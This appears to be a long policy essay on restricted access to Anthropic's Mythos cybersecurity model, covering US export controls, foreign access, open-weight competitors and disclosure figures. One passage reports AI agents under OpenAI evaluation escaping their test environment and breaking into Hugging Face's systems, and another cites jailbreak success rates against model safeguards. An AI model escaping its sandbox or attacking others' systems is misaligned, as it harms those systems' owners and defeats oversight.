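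Congress had several relevant proposals before it in 2026. The Center for American Progress regards two of them, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with these problems. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the Commerce Department's legal position. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

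Some Democrats and Republicans agree about what is missing. On 18 June two House members from each party asked Lutnick what legal authority, technical evaluation and review process were behind the directive, and what the criteria were for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thought the California judge had been too hard on the Pentagon but agreed that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

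The Commerce Department could do part of this without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department use an existing category for new technologies to publish a control on models above a stated technical threshold, so that every developer would know what worries the government. That would replace private letters with a common rule, but it wouldn't create a right of appeal.

A new law would also have to change the existing export-control exemption. If Congress set up a careful licensing system but left the exemption as it is, officials who found the new procedure inconvenient could send another private letter instead. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply to every restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses.

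## The claims of other countries

Hospitals and banks in other countries run much of the same software as American ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can exploit it anywhere. So far, Anthropic, an American company, and the US government have decided who may use the strongest tools for finding such flaws. Most of the people at risk cannot vote in the United States and have no dealings with Anthropic. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use these models.

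A country can benefit from Project Glasswing even if none of its organizations are members, since repairs to shared code reach users everywhere. But American partners are unlikely to scan software written for one country's tax office or water company. People abroad also have to trust the partners to share their findings. In the spring, according to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. No European institution could see the findings.

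### Who outside the United States got access

Britain had an early advantage because its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. British companies seemed likely to follow quickly when Bloomberg published *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) on 16 April, but none confirmed that it had joined Glasswing until BT (2026), the telecoms company, did so on 8 June. Banks may have joined earlier without announcing it.

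The expansion of 2 June brought in organisations from more than 15 countries. TechCrunch, relying on the Financial Times, described these as "countries friendly to the U.S." (quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). It named fourteen: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None of the fourteen is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said that most of the new members also provide critical infrastructure to many other countries, and that it intended to expand "much further" geographically. A French supplier can protect its customers in Senegal, but they don't choose what it scans.

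Fewer than ten organisations in India, a country of about 1.4 billion people, got access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The organisations, which have not been named, are both public and private. They got access weeks after India's technology ministry and its software industry association, Nasscom, held meetings to seek it. Government lobbying may have helped, which would disadvantage countries whose governments Anthropic has less reason to listen to.

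ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited much longer for access to Anthropic's Mythos model than the first reports suggested. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) said that Anthropic was going to admit the agency. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had both received access. An ENISA official then confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on arrangements for "secure access" on the European side, so Anthropic wasn't responsible for all of the delay.

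Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. The agency may use the model only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that Britain's AI Security Institute didn't have it either. If so, the institute, which had helped establish what the first Mythos could do, was a version behind the approved users.

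### What the June directive did to foreign users

The US banned foreign users on 12 June, four days after BT announced its membership. Chatham House says the EU lost its access days after Anthropic offered it, although ENISA had only been offered access and did not yet have it. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so foreign partners still using the April preview may have been able to continue.

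After the partial reopening on 26 June, a British engineer could use Mythos 5 if she worked at an approved American bank, but not if she worked at BT. Officials did not publish a way for a foreign organisation to show that it was safe.

Not all foreign defenders regained access to Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Techzine reports that the model remained available only to approved US organisations. Two days later, Chatham House wrote that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to admit a broader group, including international partners. ENISA got access about ten weeks after the controls ended.

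The United States has a security reason to be careful about foreign users. Each new organisation given access is another place someone could steal it from, and a foreign agency might pass the model to colleagues who break into other countries' networks. But these risks are a reason to check foreign organisations individually rather than exclude them all. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes and defenders leaves the United States worse prepared for a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash, because governments would have less of the evidence and cooperation they need. An attack on a large European bank could quickly cause problems for American banks too.

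RUSI expects the shutdown to strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over important models, and to push other countries towards open-weight models. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. But the European Commission estimates that developing its own frontier models would cost hundreds of billions of euros. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* compares that with two investments in the Commission's plan, of €200 million and €100 million. European defenders will probably depend on American models for their most advanced work for years.

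### OpenAI's offer to the European Commission

While Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI offered the Commission its own security model. teiss' *AI governance in the EU* describes an "EU Cyber Action Plan" to give European businesses, governments, security authorities and EU institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI wanted to ensure that Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure were properly defended. The previous week, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

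OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic first announced it. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already released Astra, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos 5 to vetted organisations.

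The teiss article, by an author at a training company, presents the offer as a sign that OpenAI believes in broad access. But OpenAI also limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users, and it had an obvious commercial reason to be generous to a large market where people were annoyed with its competitor. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the offer helped European defenders and strengthened the Commission's bargaining position, since the Commission now needed Anthropic's model less urgently.

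Competition between the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI can't protect Europe from the American government, which restricted both in June. A European electricity company with accounts at both could lose the best model from each at the same time.

### Why a right to inspect a model isn't a right to use it

The EU's AI Act gives it some power over American developers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the Act and has had powers to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Article 91* summary describes the power to request documents and information from a developer. Under a stronger power, described in the *Article 92* summary, the office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the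 model, including its source code. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or make it withdraw the model from the EU market.

RUSI contrasts these powers with the US government's early look at new models under the order of 2 June, which depends on a classified threshold. Outsiders cannot check whether officials applied that threshold consistently, whereas anyone can read the European law and argue that the AI Office has gone beyond it. RUSI accepts that a government may have a legitimate reason to examine a model, but objects to the secret criteria and the privileged place they give to one country.

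The European system also has weaknesses. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give independent evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The Next Web reports that the office began enforcement with a team of only 36 people, which may be too few to use its published powers.

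Even a well-staffed AI Office could not give a Spanish hospital access to Mythos. It could investigate whether Anthropic's safeguards work, which would help the hospital in another way, but Article 92 doesn't entitle anyone to scan their own software with the model. The heaviest penalty, taking the model off the European market, would leave European defenders worse off. In the spring, a Commission spokesperson said that "if needed" the Commission would obtain access to Mythos using powers that take effect in August. Those powers might have secured access for an evaluation, but ENISA wanted the model for defence. ENISA eventually got access through an agreement with Anthropic, and the Commission hasn't said whether the approaching powers influenced that agreement.

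The Commission's action plan deals with defensive use separately. By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are due to write a "European Blueprint for structured access", with criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers. The blueprint should cover how to identify eligible organisations, what security they need, and what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. It should also encourage developers to tell Europeans early about planned access programmes. The Commission will also look at buying access jointly with member states.

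None of this will bind Anthropic, because the blueprint is guidance and creates no new obligations for developers. The plan also includes a secure platform where organisations can test models for cyber defence, but they will need their own access keys, so a hospital that Anthropic has turned away couldn't use Mythos there. The blueprint could still make a difference if developers found it convenient. For example, Anthropic knows little about which Slovenian utilities matter most, and European authorities could give it a list with the security checks already done.

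### The trouble with putting democratic allies first

If a developer can't admit every country at once, it might seem sensible to start with democratic allies. Courts and elections restrain their governments, which are less likely to use a hacking model against journalists or the opposition. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should also avoid contributing to abuses, so a developer can't reasonably give the model to a security service without considering how it will be used.

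But the company would have to decide which countries are democratic enough. Researchers who rate democracies disagree about India, for example, and Indian organisations were among the June newcomers. The company would have to pick or invent a rating, choose a cut-off, and answer any government that disputed its score. It could avoid this by admitting countries friendly to the United States, but then it would be following American foreign policy instead of testing for democracy.

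The judgement becomes harder when people disagree about who governs. Suppose two candidates claim to have won an election and each controls part of the state. The national cybersecurity agency, now loyal to one of them, applies for access. Granting it strengthens that side, but refusing may leave the agency unable to protect hospitals and banks that both sides need. Refusing isn't neutral either, because leaving one side's systems undefended could also affect who wins.

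A government that the company admitted as a safe ally might gradually become less democratic, replacing independent judges, closing newspapers and using its security agency against opponents. The country would rarely stop being democratic on a single day, so the company would have to choose when to cut off its access. Acting too early would punish an elected government on disputed evidence, while waiting might let the agency use the model against the people it was supposed to protect. An American company would find it particularly hard to apply the same test to its own government, which helps review new members of the company's highest tier.

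Powerful countries outside the group would also pressure it. They might threaten a smaller member's trade unless it shared what it had, or threaten the company's staff and customers. An ordinary software company has no good way to resist such a government, and no authority to ask its own country's diplomats to help a foreign customer.

These cases show that a developer is badly placed to rank democracies. Somebody still has to judge governments, though, when deciding whether a foreign security agency should get a model that writes exploits. It helps to decide separately whether to admit a water company in the same country, because the people who drink its water need protection whether or not their government is democratic.

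### Infrastructure criteria, allied agreements and an international body

A developer could select organisations by the services they run rather than by country. Anthropic's June criterion partly did this, but its threshold of 100 million people works badly for most countries, because fewer than twenty have that many inhabitants. The company that runs New Zealand's power grid could never reach that threshold by serving New Zealanders. A fairer rule would also consider what share of a country's people depend on a service and whether they have an alternative.

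Under an infrastructure rule, a government could still take over an operator's account. Anthropic's October criteria already included this risk. A lawyer can investigate it more easily than a company can rate a democracy. Where the risk is high, the developer could offer a product that returns only a suggested patch. The operator could still repair its systems, but an oppressive government would gain much less from taking over the account.

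For the most dangerous forms of access, allied governments could agree on which agencies and operators to trust. Voters could hold their governments responsible for the choice, and diplomats could handle disputes that a company's security team shouldn't have to settle. The European Commission wants closer cooperation among "like-minded partners" to keep frontier models secure and available for trusted uses. An agreement could require notice before one country cuts off access for another's defenders, and limit how long an emergency ban could last without consultation.

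An agreement among allies depends on the American government keeping it. RUSI mentions Microsoft's promise to its European customers to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A similar promise from Anthropic would have helped little on 12 June, when the company had 90 minutes to comply, but it might have shortened the ban. An agreement among allies also offers nothing to other countries. Nigeria or Brazil could reasonably ask why a group of richer countries should decide how well hospitals there can defend themselves.

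An international body could represent those countries, but it would have trouble choosing who gets the model. A body open to every state would include governments whose hackers the programme is meant to keep out, and the United States would be unlikely to let them vote on who receives an American company's most dangerous product. Chatham House considers global governance a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies, and notes that the Trump administration prefers agreements with individual countries to decisions by large international groups.

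In a more limited role, the body could publish common criteria for infrastructure, collect requests from countries with little bargaining power, and make sure affected countries hear about serious flaws. RUSI suggests agreeing first on a common vocabulary and minimum disclosure rules, and later on formal standards that other governments could adapt. The developer and the US government would still control the servers, but a country they left out could at least show which published criterion it met.

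### What the G7, the Paris Call and the United Nations have said about access

The G7 came closest to discussing access itself. Its leaders met at Evian in France in June, while the ban on foreign users was in force. Chatham House reports attempts there to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models, but warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between countries inside and outside it. RUSI says that European leaders did not discuss the directive when they met Trump, Dario Amodei and other AI executives, and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Meanwhile, the White House and Anthropic were working out between themselves how to judge the severity of flaws in AI models.

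On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". An alert could help a Canadian bank protect itself after an incident elsewhere, but neither alerts nor outside testing would give the bank a way to apply for access to Mythos.

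Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Countries could use that framework to decide who should get a restricted model, but Guterres was addressing AI risks in general and didn't settle that question. Even if countries meet his deadline of November 2027, the framework will come after Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos.

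## The case for wide access instead of a chosen group

Many critics of Glasswing would drop the chosen group altogether. A Nigerian hospital, for example, would then not have to argue for a place in it. The critics disagree about what should replace the group. Some would release the model to everyone and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Others would check people's identities and admit any legitimate defender who applied. Supporters of open-weight models would let anyone download the model and run it.

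These proposals differ in what they would let the same person do. Suppose a freelance researcher wants to show that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit for it. If everyone had the model with safeguards, the filters would probably stop her. Open verification would let her go ahead once she had proved her identity and occupation. An open-weight model would let both her and a thief start immediately.

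### Release to everyone with safeguards

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected in June to the government's ban on foreign users. It argued that free expression requires access to important software tools, including AI models. In the 1990s, EFF fought export controls on encryption and helped establish that American law protects code as speech. It also argued that other developers were already closing the gap with Mythos, so a ban would deprive the public of the best tools without making anyone safer. EFF was not objecting to Glasswing, and it accepts that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. Its argument supports general access as the default, though good evidence of danger could outweigh it.

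Anthropic moved toward wide access when it released Fable 5. Being chosen now matters only for work that the filters block, and a company that Anthropic wrongly turns away can still use a very strong general model.

The case for wide access depends on the safeguards holding. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, tested simple ways of getting around safeguards. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and never on the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers were comparing their employer's product with a competitor's, and skilled testers have come closer to defeating Fable's filters. Still, filters that stop simple tricks keep out many of the people who couldn't write an exploit themselves.

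The filters also stop people with good reasons for asking. Anthropic puts the share of sessions affected at under 5%, but Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) points out that an average doesn't show whose work the filters interrupt. If most sessions are about documents and ordinary code, the filters could block a large share of security research and still affect few sessions overall.

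In July, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, could not use a leading commercial model to investigate a break-in. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Analysing their activity meant sending the model large numbers of real attack commands, and the model's provider blocked the requests because its filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The security team instead used an older Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

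The filters had slowed the defenders and done nothing to stop the attack. A verified account might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had arranged one beforehand, since even a two-day approval is slow during a break-in. The company itself advises having a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. *When guardrails go wrong* argues more broadly from the case that developers should reserve safeguards for clearly harmful requests. That would have helped Hugging Face, but most hacking requests aren't clearly harmful or clearly innocent, which is why OpenAI began checking who was asking.

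### Open verification of any legitimate defender

OpenAI has made the fullest case for wider access. In its April cybersecurity action plan, the company argues for giving advanced models to trusted defenders rather than only to a small approved group, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. The plan would extend access to federal, state and local governments, smaller infrastructure providers, and companies whose work protects many customers at once.

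Wide access is attractive mainly because defenders can apply for it themselves. Under Glasswing, most organisations had to wait for Anthropic to notice them, and no company knows everyone who maintains important code. A maintainer in Peru with no contacts at OpenAI can still send in a passport and a description of her work.

In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, David Mussington writes that the April list left out small-town water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives, regional hospitals and mid-sized manufacturers. Mussington, who used to run infrastructure security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says Glasswing "protects the protected". The June expansion only partly answered this complaint, because it favoured organisations with enormous reach.

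But Mussington also says that these operators lack security teams that could run such a model. An open application form would do little for them, and he wants the federal agencies responsible for each sector to bring them the tools. Verification most helps people who have skills but no connections, such as independent researchers and small security firms. Even for them, verification has become less open, because OpenAI and Anthropic both now reserve the most dangerous work for organisations.

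### Support for open-weight models

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August as an answer to Mythos. In a post quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it wrote, "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces", and called for an "open shield" as well. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed developers otherwise control. Z.ai also offered to audit selected open-source projects.

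Open-weight models have practical advantages for defenders, several of which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A hospital can run the model privately, adapt it to its own systems, and rely on it without fearing that the provider will change or withdraw it. Foreign defenders had good reason to value that reliability after the American ban in June. Open-weight models are also cheaper. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

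The disadvantage of releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3. Although it campaigns for openness, it therefore held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. That head start was much shorter than the one Anthropic gave its chosen group. Z.ai also planned to keep the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, compared this approach to a Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics".

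Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days later that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. But the point about losing control doesn't depend on Brockman's motives, and Z.ai accepts it too.

### The argument that effort belongs in resilience

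An essay from a Washington think tank, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), connects these complaints in a larger argument against restriction. Combined with Mussington's point about who is left out, it goes as follows:

1. Other developers catch up within months, so a model's abilities don't stay exclusive for long.
2. Most of the organisations that need defending are outside any list a developer could draw up.
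3. Meanwhile the chosen members, the developer and the officials who approve access gain power over everyone else.
4. Governments and companies should therefore put their effort into patching, better infrastructure and systems that can withstand attacks.

Anthropic's numbers support the second step, since Glasswing's roughly 200 members in June were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands it thought would need such tools. Repairs to shared code also help those outside the group, but no member will scan a small utility's own control software.

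For the third step, the Stimson Center cites Fable 5's first days on sale. When filters flagged a request as an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Anthropic had a weaker model answer without telling the user. Researchers were angry, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. A developer that can quietly weaken a competitor's tools has power that has little to do with stopping hackers. The export ban the next day showed that officials had even more power than the developer.

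The fourth step is weaker because it assumes that restricting access takes money or attention away from resilience. The essay notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The cut is a strong reason to criticise the budget, but the essay doesn't show that the administration proposed it because it was relying on restricted models. Vetting a few hundred organisations must cost far less than $700 million. Glasswing also paid for some of the work the Stimson Center wants, through credits and donations for open-source security. Political attention is scarcer than money, and the essay may be right that the argument over who gets Mythos has crowded out duller questions about patching.

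The argument depends mostly on its first step. Careful selection would be worth a great deal of trouble if other developers needed ten years to match Mythos, but pointless if they needed a week. The Stimson Center relies on an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It concludes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but can't be a lasting solution.

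A short lag also weakens the third step, because the members' advantage would end once others got the model. The advantage lasts only if the same members keep getting new models early, as Anthropic's partners have so far.

### How quickly others caught up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview had a much clearer lead in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. On a combination of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. But it found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mussington cites researchers who got a mid-range open-weight model to find ten unknown flaws in Google's Chrome by building software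 around it to organise the search.

So defenders outside Glasswing could already do much of the searching for flaws in April if they had the skill and money. But they lacked a model that could reliably prove which flaws were dangerous, and such proof saves a lot of human checking.

OpenAI was the first competitor to get close. It released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The model roughly matched an early version of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI found that the version partners received was much better at writing exploits. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated 32-step network takeover that no model had finished before Mythos Preview, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's testing centre for AI.)

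Open-weight models took longer to catch up. AISI measures their lag by finding the closed model with similar results and comparing release dates. In July it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI warned that these results didn't show how soon open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

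The next release suggested that they might need a while. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

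GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap in August. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% at reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% against 78.0% at turning flaws into exploits. Irregular, a security research firm, found that it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Mantell and Stewart (2026) were a little more cautious in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 23 October. They put the best open-weight model level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, about when Mythos Preview came out.

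The clearest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which reports that Moonshot's new model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security than AISI's older ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published its model's weights in November, so anyone could download a comparable model about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI thinks this lag has stayed roughly the same since July.

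Lambert's estimate was therefore about right, though slightly too long for this ability. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models in six to twelve months, which meant December at the earliest. OpenAI and Moonshot had them by then, and so did Z.ai if Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 is accurate. Three companies are hardly "many", but attackers need only one model they can download.

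### What a few months are worth

Supporters of restriction can accept all of this evidence. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", during which defenders with the best closed models can act before everyone has similar abilities. Five to seven months is long enough to find and repair many serious flaws in widely used software, but not to replace the old equipment in a water plant. The usefulness of the head start therefore depends on how many repairs people finished and installed in that time, so the Stimson Center is right to emphasize patching.

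Users can remain at risk after developers publish a security fix, until the fix reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each. Setting up the Firefox experiments had cost about $100,000. The researchers spent a similar amount on Chrome, but the model failed against it. Once an open-weight model can do this, defenders have to deliver each fix within days. That supports spending on resilience, but it also shows why defenders needed the months before August, when few attackers had such a tool.

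Lambert came to doubt that restricting Mythos had mattered much. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month without obvious disaster. A rush of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for a costly period of turbulence.

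His comparison also had a problem even before October. When GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had already spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and its competitors to look for flaws. They would not have had that preparation in April. A fairly quiet September therefore doesn't show whether the danger was exaggerated or the head start worked.

Developers can correct some mistakes about access but not others, which matters when the evidence is this uncertain. If Anthropic restricts a model for too long, it can open access the following week, although defenders will have lost time. But nobody can recall the copies of a model whose weights Moonshot released too early. In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, but the leading ones are Chinese, and American rules can't delete what people elsewhere have downloaded. Because a release can't be undone, there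 is a good reason to wait before publishing the weights of a model that is well ahead of all the others. The case for waiting is much weaker when a similar model is already available to download.

A developer could use the same test to decide when to stop choosing users. Since November, an attacker who wanted something like Mythos 5 has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding that level of ability mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Mythos 5.2 is newer, and there may still be a good reason to restrict whatever it can do that no open-weight model can. But a group that always gets the latest model first could stay about five months ahead of everyone else indefinitely. A developer could avoid this by setting an end date for each restriction when it announces the model, and extending the restriction only if tests showed that open-weight models were still well behind.

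## What the restricted release achieved and how well it held

A head start protects people outside the chosen group only if members repair software that outsiders also run and attackers have nothing similar in the meantime. Supporters of Project Glasswing assume both conditions were mostly met. Critics point out that few of the flaws found have a fix, and that unauthorised users were running Mythos Preview within two weeks of the launch. Anthropic has published enough figures to partly check the repairs, but much less about security.

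### What Anthropic promised and published

In April Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the deadline as 6 July and advised readers to put off any decision that depended on the model's reputation until then. Anthropic published its fullest account early, on 22 May, and doesn't seem to have published a separate report in July. In the May update, it gave totals and a few examples but kept most details secret until users had installed the fixes. It also opened a public dashboard, which it has updated several times since.

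*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 8 June 2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the rest. Anthropic had a good reason for some of the secrecy, because researchers by convention wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. The dashboard's ledger partly makes up for the secrecy by showing a digital fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic didn't change the details.

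Glasswing's partners mostly scan their own software, and they have reported far more flaws than Anthropic has reported in open-source code. By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders can't check these totals. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products never appears on Anthropic's dashboard.

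### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

The open-source figures are more informative because Anthropic reports what happened at each step. By May it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produced 23,019 candidates (suspected flaws that nobody had yet checked). The later steps in this table cover only the candidates that seemed serious.

| Step, as of 22 May | Flaws | Share |
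|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| High or critical, by the model's own rating | 6,202 | 26.9% of all candidates |
| Human check completed | 1,752 | 28.2% of the 6,202 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 90.6% of the 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of the 1,752 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 | 8.5% of the 6,202 |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% of the 530 |

The 530 disclosed flaws include 175 that the model had rated high or critical but no person had checked. Anthropic sent these to maintainers who had asked for raw findings. The other 355 or so had gone through the checks, and they make up roughly a third of the 1,094 confirmed serious flaws.

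The model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. About 8.5% of them had been reported to a maintainer, and about 1.2% had been patched. False alarms explain little of why so few were patched, since nine in ten of the checked findings were real. Most of the flaws were still waiting for someone to check them.

The model exaggerated how serious the flaws were, and maintainers later judged it more harshly than the outside firms had. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

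The figure of 75 also partly reflected timing, since many maintainers were still within the 90-day period. Anthropic may have missed a few fixes because some maintainers don't announce them.

### The November figures and VulnCheck's objections

Later updates cover every severity and all of Anthropic's models, so they need a different baseline. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the equivalent totals for 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and 97 of the flaws (6.1%) had a patch. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and 629 of the flaws (12.4%) had a patch (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled, but seven in eight flaws still had no known fix.

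The backlog of candidates awaiting outside review also grew. By November, Anthropic had 37,966 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (16.8%) and confirmed 6,009 as real.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, says Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between early September and November. Cornelißen traced the difference to the ledger, where 217 entries have the status "fixed". The 629 figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The dashboard's equivalent figure in early September was 421, so by that measure maintainers had fixed about 200 more flaws in two months.

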